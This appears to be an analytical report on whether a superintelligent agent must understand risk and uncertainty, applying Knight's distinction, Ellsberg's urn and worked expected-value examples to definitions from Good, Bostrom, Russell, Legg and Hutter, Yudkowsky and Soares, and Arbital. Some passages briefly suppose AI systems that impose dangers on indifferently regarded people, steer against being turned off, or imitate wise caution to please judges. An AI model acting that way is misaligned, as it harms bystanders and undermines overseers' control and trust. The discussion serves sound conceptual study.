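# Does superintelligence require an understanding of risk and uncertainty?

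## The question, and what understanding risk consists of

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Planning well seems to take some grasp of what could go wrong, so we might expect such an intellect to understand risk at least as well as people do, but it is less clear that it would have to. A risk-blind agent, as this report uses the term, is far above human level in mathematics, engineering, persuasion and most other work, but has no idea how unreliable its own forecasts are, or never allows for events it has not thought of. Could such an agent be superintelligent, or does superintelligence necessarily bring an understanding of risk and uncertainty? Some people find the answer obvious. *Alignment is not intelligent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that ignoring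 unknowns is not intelligent. But "necessarily" can mean several things here, and each makes a different claim about superintelligence.

### Three readings of "necessarily"

One claim is that superintelligence includes an understanding of risk by definition, so an agent without that understanding isn't superintelligent, whatever else it achieves. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, where they call robustness to novel situations "one pillar of general intelligence" and doubt that a system without it deserves the name. A definition settles what to call the agent, but not whether anyone could build it or how much damage it could do.

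A stronger claim is that any agent, whatever its design, must understand risk and uncertainty to perform well. Mathematics can help here, but much depends on the tasks. A chess program doesn't need to allow for unheard-of moves, because the rules define every legal move. An agent can also perform robustly without understanding anything. Lehman and colleagues define robustness as the capacity to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in novel and unforeseeable situations. One of their examples is the zebra mussel, which crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and outcompeted the native species. The mussels did not understand their situation, but evolution had already eliminated the more fragile lineages. So a proof that high performance requires robustness would not yet prove that the agent itself must understand risk, since the process that produced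 the agent might have already made it robust.

The weakest claim is that high intelligence usually comes with an understanding of risk in the minds observed so far. This could be true and still tell us little about machines. Lehman and colleagues write that machines may have some facets of intelligence without others that accompany them in humans. They offer this as one explanation for why some systems discuss philosophy fluently but make basic mistakes.

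### Knight's distinction

The word "risk" also has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five in wide technical use: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the fact that a decision is made with known probabilities. The last is related to a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. With uncertainty, there is generally no such group because the situation is too nearly unique. For example, an insurer that covers thousands of similar houses faces mostly risk, while a manufacturer launching a product unlike any before it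 faces mostly uncertainty.

Clear cases of known probabilities hardly ever occur outside textbook examples with dice and coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that treating a real decision as one under risk simplifies it, often usefully. For example, engineers can treat failure frequencies as known for a component with a long service record, but not for a new type of component, where they have only experts' estimates.

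Later writers have given unmeasurable uncertainty other names, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) collects "deep", "severe" and "radical". These names tend to cover two different situations. For instance, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) call a situation radically uncertain when one cannot list all the outcomes or can assign them only arbitrary probabilities. A deck of cards shows the difference. The chance of drawing an ace from a complete deck is 4 in 52, which is risk. But *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that an unknown deck may have missing or duplicated cards, and may include jokers. If cards may be missing, a player still knows that an ace could turn up but has no good estimate of the chance, which is uncertainty. If the deck holds a joker and the player has never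 heard of jokers, the player's list of outcomes is incomplete. The joker is then an unknown unknown, a phrase that Donald Rumsfeld used at a Pentagon briefing in February 2002 and that Rueß and Burton (2022) take as their epigraph in *Safe AI*. Knight also allowed for such events, ending his list of factors with occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

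Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote as a representative sceptic, thought Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty invalid because we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Knight himself conceded that when only a single case is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. The individual turns his opinion into a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and feels towards it as he would towards any other probability.

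### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes choices that no such fraction can explain. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown share of 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
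| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III. If they were choosing by probabilities, the first preference would mean that P(red) > P(black). The second would mean that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red). No assignment of probabilities satisfies both, whatever the size of the prize. The pattern also violates the statistician Leonard Savage's principle that if two bets pay the same in some event, the amount they pay in that event should not affect the choice between them. Yellow is such an event within each pair of bets.

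Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond to payoffs, likelihoods and the quality of their information, which he called its ambiguity. The chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of black could be anywhere from zero to two thirds.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He relied on what people said they would do in a hypothetical case, and cited an almost identical experiment by Chipman as support. He was impressed that thoughtful people, including Savage, stuck to their choices after he had shown them the conflict. Others, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, did not choose this way, or said that they would not. Samuelson had probably noticed that information about the black balls was missing. A person can see that a probability has little evidence behind it and still decide to bet as if black and red were equally likely. Ellsberg's pattern of choices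 is therefore good evidence that someone has noticed that a probability is poorly grounded, but its absence is not evidence that they have missed this.

### Four abilities

An understanding of risk divides into four abilities, and an agent might have some of them without the others:

1. attaching sound probabilities to known outcomes;
2. noticing when probabilities are poorly grounded;
3. allowing for outcomes that are not on the list;
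4. knowing how reliable one's own judgement is.

Assigning sound probabilities is harder than it looks, even when the list is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail, which is wrong because a single fire can destroy them together. Lehman and colleagues trace the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 partly to a similar mistake by lenders, who assumed that defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated.

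Noticing that an estimate is poorly grounded means reassessing it after making it. Ellsberg imagined a person who has used all the available evidence to reach an estimate and then asks, "How much do I really know about the problem?"

People can prepare for an outcome without naming it, though they would have to name it to give it a probability. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, remark that to identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel. Standard decision theory offers little help with unlisted outcomes because it takes the options and their possible consequences as given, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes in *Risk Analysis under Structural Uncertainty* (2018). Engineers can still prepare for such outcomes. They commonly build bridges to carry two or three times the greatest load they predict, which gives some protection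 against dangers for which they have no probability. They also keep watching for problems after the design is finished. Before air bags came into mass use around 1990, safety engineers tested them on dummies of many builds, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The bags still caused injuries that the tests had not revealed, and engineers reduced these by studying real accidents.

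Knowing one's own reliability is part of what psychologists call metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework of cognitive abilities for assessing AI, counts knowledge of one's own limitations as metacognition. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. The usual measure is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence prove true. Knowing one's own reliability differs from noticing that a figure has little evidence behind it, since a forecaster can have excellent evidence and habitually misread it. Knight thought that people's confidence in their judgements is largely independent of how good those judgements are.

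### A worked example

Suppose an agent cares only about its expected gain. Plan A gains 10 for certain. Plan B gains 15 if it works and loses 100 if it fails. If *p* is the probability of failure, Plan B is worth

15(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 15 − 115*p*.

Plan B's expected value is 12.7 at a 2% failure rate, which makes it the better plan, but falls to 9.25 at 5%, which makes Plan A better. The plans tie where 115*p* = 5, at a failure rate of about 4.35%.

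Suppose the agent lists every way it can think of for Plan B to fail, correctly calculates that these add up to 2%, and chooses Plan B. If failures it never listed add another 3 percentage points, the true failure rate is 5%, and the agent has passed up 10 for an expected gain of 9.25. This is the worse choice even without considering human caution or human values, because the agent wanted the higher expected gain and took the lower. Plan B will probably still succeed on any single occasion, since it works 95% of the time.

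The agent could have chosen correctly without identifying any of the failures it had missed. Adding about 2.4 percentage points for "something else" would have changed its decision, and it might have known to do so from its own record, if plans it rated at 2% had failed about 5% of the time. Doubt about the calculation can have the same effect. Suppose the agent is 90% confident in its calculation and expects a 30% failure rate if the calculation is wrong. The overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, which makes Plan A the better choice. Well over half of that 4.8% comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. Hansson (2004) makes the same point about technology in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, arguing that for people who have to rely on experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the dominant part of the risk.

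A reserve can also be too large. If unlisted failures add only 1 point, Plan B is worth 11.55, and an agent that sets aside 3 points and therefore chooses Plan A gives up 1.55. Understanding risk is therefore not the same as being cautious. An agent surprised by extra failures was unlucky, rather than blind to risk, if nothing in its evidence or its record hinted at them.

The example also gives a reply to Friedman. Suppose two agents both put Plan B's failure rate at 2%. The first has a long record of similar plans. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that Plan B never fails and a 10% chance that it fails one time in five, which averages to the same 2% and the same 12.7. A test that reveals Plan B's true failure rate is worth almost nothing to the first agent. It is worth 1.8 to the second, who could then take Plan B at 15 nine times in ten and Plan A at 10 otherwise, for an average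 of 14.5. Both agents have numerical probabilities for everything, but they should still behave differently. An agent that kept only the 2% figure would see no reason to run the test.

### Disliking a risk, acting on it, and caring whom it harms

Two agents can agree on every fact about a gamble and still choose differently. Suppose both estimate Plan B's failure rate at 3%. An agent that maximises expected gain values the plan at 11.55 and takes it. An agent that counts losses double values it at 15 × 0.97 − 200 × 0.03 = 8.55 and takes Plan A. They differ in risk attitude, which is how much an agent likes or dislikes a gamble it understands. Knight also separated a person's confidence in a judgement from their feeling about taking chances at that level of confidence.

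He also saw that people trust to luck, acting on assumptions in ways their own opinion of those assumptions does not warrant. An agent might know that Plan B fails 5% of the time, want the higher expected gain, and choose Plan B anyway. It understands the risk but fails to act on that understanding. An observer who sees only the choice can't distinguish this failure from ignorance, and so can't conclude from reckless decisions alone that an agent is risk-blind.

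For anyone worried about dangerous agents, the most important separation concerns who bears the loss. Suppose the 100 falls on somebody else and the agent does not care about them. Plan B is now worth 15(1 − *p*) to the agent, which will prefer it to a certain 10 until the failure rate reaches one in three. Such an agent could have all four abilities perfectly, know the danger in detail, and still impose it on others. Moral philosophers disagree about what is wrong with doing that. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, utilitarian theory makes no moral distinction between exposing oneself and exposing someone else to a serious danger for the same advantage. For theories based on rights, Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm must be before imposing it on a person no longer violates that person's rights. A more accurate estimate of *p* does not answer that question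 or give an indifferent agent a reason to consider it.

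## How definitions of superintelligence judge an agent that does not understand risk

Few definitions of superintelligence mention risk or uncertainty. Whether an agent that doesn't understand risk qualifies therefore depends on other criteria, such as how many fields it outperforms people in, how well it achieves its goals and how accurately it predicts. A definition can also treat the four abilities differently. For example, it might exclude an agent that can't estimate odds but include one that never allows for surprises.

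### Surpassing people at everything, or nearly everything

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives one of the earliest and strictest definitions, a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". I. J. Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, so he is unlikely to have meant to exclude estimating odds. Doubting an estimate, imagining what could go wrong and judging one's own reliability are intellectual activities too, so an agent that does any of these worse than a good actuary is not ultraintelligent. *Advanced agent properties*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, similarly defines a superintelligence as performing strictly better than every human on every cognitive problem.

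Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, but his best-known argument depends on only one, designing machines. He reasoned that because this is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. An agent could surpass people at designing machines while being very bad at judging its own forecasts, at least if design work exposes its mistakes quickly. Good added, in a passage that Bostrom (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence*, that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. A machine that doesn't know how reliable it is might be perfectly docile and still give bad advice about controlling it, as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

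Bostrom's early definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), comes closest to naming an understanding of risk. It requires an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people "in practically every field", and Bostrom counted social skills, creativity in science and "general wisdom" among those fields. Bostrom did not explain "general wisdom" when he introduced it, but it is hard to see how someone could be generally wise and have no sense of what they don't know.

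Bostrom wrote that his definition excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By the same reasoning, being unable to tell a good forecast from a guess should count against an agent. It might not disqualify the agent, however, because Bostrom objected to weakness in many fields, and an agent that does not understand risk might be weak in only one.

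Bostrom's tentative 2014 definition leaves out general wisdom and requires only that the intellect greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Wilks (2019) quotes a looser wording from Bostrom, "across many very general cognitive domains", and says Bostrom concedes that it is vague. Wilks explains that the definition needs many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. "Many" allows a large gap in an agent's abilities, while the size of the gap that "virtually all" allows depends on how one counts domains.

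The 2014 definition admits an agent that does not understand risk only if this does limited damage in most of the things the agent does. Doctors reason about risk to decide whether to operate, engineers to decide how thick to make a beam, and scientists to decide whether a result is a fluke. If blindness to risk pulled the agent below human level in medicine, engineering, investment, military planning and experimental science, it would fail in too many domains to meet the "virtually all" standard. If reasoning about risk were the only failure on a list of 100 domains, and the agent were superb at the other 99, it would pass.

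This could happen if the agent were good enough at everything else. Suppose the best plan people can find gains 10 for certain. The agent, a far better engineer, finds a plan that gains 40 if it works and loses 100 if it fails. It sees no way for the plan to fail and treats success as certain, when the true failure rate is 5%. The plan is worth

0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 100 = 33,

so the agent does more than three times as well as people while being badly wrong about the risk. If failure costs 560, the plan is worth exactly 10 and the agent's advantage is gone. If failure costs 10,000, the plan is worth −462. A definition based on performance therefore gives different verdicts on the same agent, depending on how bad the failures in its surroundings can be.

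An observer may also have to wait a long time for the failures. If each plan independently has a 5% chance of failing, there is about a 60% chance that ten plans all succeed. If the chance of failure is one in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred plans all succeed. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives the example of somebody who steadily makes money by selling options with a simple strategy. Experienced investors suspect that the options will occasionally lose enough to wipe out all the gains. Until that happens, the seller may appear to be better at investing than more careful colleagues. To apply Bostrom's definition properly, an observer would have to know the agent's expected performance, including in disasters that haven't happened.

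In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes a real system that failed because an assumption stopped holding. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund complex used a program to sell a large number of stock-index futures at a speed that depended on the market's liquidity. The program measured liquidity by trading volume, which is normally a good measure, but it had no way to detect when volume had become a bad one. High-frequency trading algorithms began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster. At the lowest point, the market had lost a trillion dollars. An automatic circuit breaker then stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied.

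Bostrom remarks that these programs were not particularly intelligent, and he calls the episode a digression from his main concern. But it also shows that a system that does not understand risk can function when something else manages the risk for it. The exchange had installed the circuit breaker because its designers correctly expected that events might one day move too fast for people to respond. An agent surrounded by such safeguards could score very well in most domains because they supplied the caution it lacked. The phrase "greatly exceeds human performance" also does not specify whether that performance belongs to the agent alone or to the agent together with its safeguards.

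Bostrom probably regards the handling of uncertainty as part of general ability. He describes human-level general intelligence as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan, and he lists poor methods for handling uncertainty among the reasons why early AI systems performed badly. Yet in his book he also treats an AI's epistemology as something its designers have to choose, and they could choose badly. Their choice includes the prior, which is the set of probabilities the agent has before it sees any evidence. If the prior gives some possibility a probability of zero, Bayesian updating can never lead the agent to believe in it, because updating multiplies the prior probability, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. The agent could have this limitation and still be far better than people at everything they have ever tried. On the 2014 definition, it would be superintelligent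 as long as the limitation spoiled its performance in few enough domains.

### Achieving goals

Other definitions measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals. For example, in a 2012 paper on the motivations of superintelligent agents, Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", which includes searching for the best plans to achieve any goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), who quote this definition in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this instrumental intelligence and distinguish it from general intelligence, the broader human kind.

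Whether a risk-blind agent has this capacity depends on what "best" means. The agent that chose Plan B in the earlier example had the failure rate wrong, but it reasoned flawlessly from that belief to its choice. If instrumental reasoning covers only this step, the agent could lack all four abilities and still be extremely intelligent. If it also covers forming beliefs, an agent that ignored its own record of failures reasoned badly.

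In a 2019 definition that Müller and Cannon also quote, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls an entity intelligent, roughly, to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Because this definition takes into account what the agent has perceived, an agent isn't less intelligent for being surprised by something it had no evidence of, but it is less intelligent if it ignored its own record showing that its estimates were too low.

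In Russell's definition, "likely" has to mean likely in fact, or at least likely on the evidence. If it meant likely in the agent's own opinion, overconfidence would make an agent more intelligent. Blindness to risk therefore lowers an agent's intelligence by an amount that depends on how much its goals are exposed to risk. An agent that wants to solve Sudoku puzzles loses almost nothing, but one that wants to keep a fishery productive for a century might lose a great deal, because it has to decide how many fish to leave in the sea with poor data about how many there are.

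Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence* tries to remove this dependence on a particular goal. They drew on more than 70 earlier definitions and concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, understood as a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has observed so far.
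- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect reward, so each environment also contains a goal.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
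- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that the weighted rewards are added up over all computable environments.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal, which weighs every computable environment by its simplicity.

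Because of the weights, an agent loses little by failing only in complex environments. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another has about a millionth of its weight (1/2^20, or 1/1,048,576). Suppose an agent earns an extra 0.001 of reward in one simple environment but nothing in a thousand environments that are each 20 bits more complex. The gain is 0.001 times the simple environment's weight. The loss is at most 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.00095, times the same weight, so the agent's overall score is higher.

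The same holds for all complex environments together. The weights of all environments add up to no more than 1, so the total weight of the environments above a given complexity shrinks towards zero as that complexity rises. For any loss, however small, there is a level of complexity beyond which an agent could fail completely in every environment and still lose less than that amount. This level may be very high, because there are so many complex environments that their combined weight shrinks slowly. Nobody can calculate the level, since no program can compute K for every environment.

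How much an agent loses by not understanding risk therefore depends on whether the surprises it fails to allow for are simple or complex. Consider an environment with two levers, where the left lever gives a reward for each of the first thousand pulls and never again, and the right lever starts giving rewards when the left one stops. A short program can describe this environment. An agent convinced that rules never change would keep pulling the left lever. It would fail in the same way in many other environments that have short descriptions and changing rules, so its score would be poor. An agent that allows for simple changes but never for complex ones, such as a market in which traders' algorithms start reacting to one another, would lose much less.

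The real world is probably one of the complex environments. A program that described it from one agent's point of view would have to specify where the agent is, whom it deals with and how they will behave. If that takes even 200 bits, an agent that fails completely in this world lowers its score by at most 2^(−200), which has 60 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. An agent could therefore have a nearly perfect score and be useless on Earth. This seems a serious objection to using the formula to decide which machines would count as superintelligent here, though the formula might still be a good measure of intelligence averaged over all the environments an agent could be in.

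The formula also gives no direct credit for understanding. An agent that knows how reliable it is will score higher only if that knowledge improves its actions. The zebra mussels from the previous section would get full credit for whatever robustness evolution gave them. And since the formula only ranks agents, anyone using it to define superintelligence would still have to choose a minimum score.

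### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, separate believing from choosing more explicitly. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define intelligence by the work it does. That work consists of prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about one outcome rather than another. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles work very differently inside, but all of them turn some other form of energy into motion.

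Two of the four abilities fall mostly under prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predictions can be scored objectively against what happens, with partial credit for uncertain ones. An agent that assigns bad probabilities to outcomes, or is far more confident than its accuracy warrants, scores worse. They also think that as minds with the same information get better at predicting, their predictions tend to converge. If they are right, a very good predictor can't remain badly overconfident about what it predicts.

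Noticing that a probability is poorly supported has more to do with steering. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good predictions take work. To predict how a physical system behaves, a scientist might have to design an experiment, realise halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. An agent that can't tell a well-supported estimate from a guess won't look for better evidence, so its later predictions will be worse too.

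As a test for risk-blindness, this account is weakest on unlisted outcomes. One of its examples is an AI that predicts what a webcam pointed at the sky will show next. Any good predictor will expect blue, grey or the dark of night, and not plaid. Suppose two predictors agree about the ordinary possibilities, but one gives "something else" a chance of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion. Their scores will be almost identical as long as the sky looks normal. The scores would differ clearly only after an extraordinary event, when it may be too late for them to matter.

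Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that more computing power and data may automatically fix a particular mistake in prediction. This is plausible for mistakes that show up in the data, as miscalibrated next-day weather forecasts would within weeks. But more data will not reliably correct a failure to allow for events that have never happened, unless the system learns from other surprises that surprises are common. Lehman and colleagues criticize machine learning largely because its standard methods do not prepare systems for such events.

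Another example is Stockfish, a chess program that steers the board towards checkmate whatever moves a human opponent finds, "short of turning Stockfish off". Being turned off is an unknown unknown for Stockfish, because its list of outcomes contains only chess positions. It can't prepare for this, although any spectator could warn of it. The gap doesn't affect how well it plays, so Stockfish deserves to be called superhuman at chess. A system that steered the whole world would need a wider list of outcomes, because the people it dealt with could turn it off.

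Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that no finite mind is perfectly efficient, so they can't require a superintelligence to be free of every defect. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, they apply the label "intelligence" to capabilities rather than the internal processes behind them. A machine that did world-class research thousands of times faster than people would have enormous effects whether or not anyone called it truly intelligent. On this view, a superintelligence doesn't have to understand risk in any deep sense, as long as it predicts and steers about as well as an agent that does in the situations that arise.

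### Errors that people can see coming

Efficiency is a more definite standard. According to Arbital, an agent is efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict. It is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict the direction in which its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if the observer can't think of a strategy that would serve the agent's own preferences better than the one it chooses. An agent efficient in both ways, relative to all of humanity and in every domain, would be "almost surely superintelligent".

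A superintelligence can be efficient without perfect knowledge. It wouldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if people could tell in advance that it would overestimate the number by 10%, it should be able to follow the same reasoning and correct its estimate. Arbital compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares. These prices are often wrong and sometimes fall sharply, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% rise or fall over the next month.

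A risk-blind agent fails this standard if people know about its blind spot. If they have seen its plans fail more often than it expected, they can predict that its next estimate of the chance of failure will also be too low. The agent isn't epistemically efficient, because people can predict the direction of its error. It isn't instrumentally efficient either, because they can see that Plan A would serve its goals better than Plan B.

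People can predict this kind of error without knowing what will go wrong, as long as they know that the agent never allows for outcomes it hasn't considered. Arbital's article makes a related point about an agent's "hypothesis space", the range of possibilities it can consider. If the truth sometimes lay within humans' hypothesis space but outside the agent's, people could predict better than the agent, so the agent would not be efficient. An efficient agent therefore cannot miss possibilities that people can usefully consider, or have a general habit of ignoring surprises that people can detect.

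An efficient agent can still have blind spots that everyone shares. An agent that shared the subprime lenders' assumption about defaults would have made a large error that those lenders could not predict, but that anyone who expected defaults to rise together could. If nobody had seen the danger, the agent could have been efficient relative to all of humanity and still made the same mistake. Efficiency therefore requires an agent to understand risk only as well as the best available human critic, whose understanding may be far from complete.

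One commenter on the article argues that any superintelligence would be efficient at every task, meaning that humans could not predict errors in its estimates. The commenter reasons that an AI would correct any bias it knew about, and that predicting the remaining errors in its own predictions is itself a task, which a superintelligence by definition does better than humans. A superintelligence would therefore already have predicted and corrected any error that humans could predict.

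The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise assumes an ability that a risk-blind agent might lack, because predicting one's own remaining errors means knowing how reliable one's judgement is. The comment shows that an agent with this ability, and the willingness to use it, would fix its other predictable mistakes. This is a good reason to think that self-knowledge matters more than the other three abilities, since an agent that had it could discover that its probabilities were bad or that it kept being surprised. But the comment doesn't show that an agent far above human level in everything else would have this ability.

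Another commenter questions whether efficiency is an important standard, having seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depend on it. People usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, not in every way. To the commenter, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI seems to change in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way, although how hard it is for humans to do anything useful does change. The commenter concludes that efficiency is enough to produce many interesting effects, but "not a necessary condition for almost anything".

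Arbital's article argues that corporations are not superintelligences because outsiders can often see their mistakes. When a company fires its chief executive, for example, its share price often jumps, because many investors had recognised the problem for years but had no way to profit from fixing it. The commenter grants that corporations may not be superintelligent on Bostrom's definition, but thinks this has little bearing on why people compare them to AI. A company can dominate an industry while making errors that are obvious to business journalists. An agent that does not understand risk might likewise fail the efficiency test and still take over much of the economy.

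A reply on the page defends efficiency as an extremely plausible result of enough raw cognitive power, and as a short answer to people who expect a powerful AI to miss a strategy that a human can easily think of. But it concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. Arbital's article on advanced agents likewise treats efficiency as sufficient but not necessary for abilities such as anticipating any tactic that humans have thought of. A comment there adds that many of the safety problems discussed are hard because the AI is not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour, and is still better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A risk-blind agent is uneven in this way. The commenters seem right that such an agent deserves attention whatever its label, but that does not make the label wrong. A demanding definition is supposed to exclude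 some very powerful agents, and they have shown that the efficiency standard does so.

### Whether to call it wisdom instead

Some accounts of mental ability, such as the framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, explicitly mention self-knowledge. With a list of separate abilities, an assessor can report that a system is far above human level in mathematics but below it in knowing its own limits, without first deciding whether the system is intelligent overall. To reach a single verdict, the assessor must still decide whether a high average is enough or every ability is necessary.

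Johnson and colleagues treat much of the understanding of risk as part of wisdom. They write that AI has become smarter, but its wisdom has not kept pace. People call it wise to recognise the limits of one's knowledge, but not usually to solve a tricky integral or write a beautiful sonnet. Johnson and colleagues argue that wisdom deals with problems that exact analysis cannot solve, for example because the outcomes are impossible to list, the underlying process is changing over time, or the situation lies far outside anyone's experience.

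The people in their examples use two layers of strategy. The lower, object-level layer consists of rules of thumb, stories about causes and formal calculations, each of which can suggest a course of action. People use the upper, metacognitive layer to gather the information that the lower strategies need, choose between those strategies when they conflict, and check whether the result is plausible. For example, Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has already lost the election and then asks what might have caused the defeat. This can bring up possibilities that he would not have found by listing risks in advance.

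The four abilities don't all fall on the same side of this division. Attaching sound probabilities to known outcomes belongs to being smart, since what the paper calls "master statisticians" would do well even in the textbook world. Intellectual humility, which Johnson and colleagues define as awareness of what one does and doesn't know, belongs to wisdom. So does scenario flexibility, which means considering the many ways a situation could unfold. Calibration is harder to place. Johnson and colleagues treat confidence judgements as a narrower and more tractable part of metacognition, which researchers can measure even in animals, but they doubt that such tests capture the judgement people need in everyday life. A system could be well calibrated on thousands of quiz questions and still fail to recognise a situation unlike any of them.

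If wisdom and intelligence were separate, a superintelligent agent could be unwise, for example by being blind to risk, but the two overlap when superintelligence is defined by performance in virtually all domains. Those domains include ones where problems resist exact analysis, such as most of politics, business and war. Johnson and colleagues argue that wiser AI would be more robust in new environments, because it would lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations and reject implausible results. Such an AI would perform better, so under this definition much of what they call wisdom is part of intelligence.

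Most models of wisdom reportedly treat concern for others and the common good as central. If Bostrom's 1998 term "general wisdom" included this concern, a superintelligence would be somewhat benevolent by definition. That would conflict with his later view that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He can avoid the conflict by taking general wisdom to mean only good judgement. An agent could then have the cognitive part of wisdom, including a full understanding of risk, and use it entirely for its own ends.

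Researchers also disagree about whether behaving wisely is enough. Johnson and colleagues warn that training an AI to give outputs that please a human judge might produce a system that often makes the same decisions as a wise person without being wise. They therefore want tests to examine the AI's reasoning as well as its outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use the word "intelligence" to refer to capabilities, would not need to examine the reasoning if the results were equally good in every situation. In practice, the reasoning is useful evidence even for them, because testers can observe only a limited number of situations, and an imitation of caution may fail in situations they haven't tested.

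### The verdicts compared

The table shows how each definition classifies an agent that lacks one of the four abilities. "Excluded" means the agent does not count as superintelligent, or as efficient in Arbital's case. "Reduced" means it counts as less intelligent, but the definition sets no cutoff.

| Definition | Cannot attach sound probabilities | Cannot notice poorly grounded probabilities | Does not allow for unlisted outcomes | Does not know its own reliability |
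|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: all intellectual activities | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Bostrom, 1998: practically every field, including general wisdom | Excluded | Probably excluded as unwise | Probably excluded as unwise | Probably excluded as unwise |
| Bostrom, 2014: virtually all domains | Excluded, since so many domains need it | Excluded only if many domains suffer | Excluded only if many domains suffer | Excluded only if many domains suffer |
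| Bostrom, 2012: instrumental reasoning, taking beliefs as given | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Russell: likely to achieve what it wants | Reduced | Reduced where better evidence was available | Reduced where past surprises gave warning | Reduced where its record showed the error |
| Legg and Hutter: weighted reward over all environments | Heavily reduced | Reduced where exploring pays | Barely reduced if it misses only intricate surprises | Reduced only if it acts worse as a result |
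| Yudkowsky and Soares: prediction and steering | Reduced | Reduced, since it seeks less evidence | Reduced, but the score may not show it until a surprise comes | Reduced |
| Arbital: efficiency relative to humanity | Excluded if people can predict the errors | Excluded if people can see a test worth running | Excluded if people can see the omission | Excluded if people can predict the errors |

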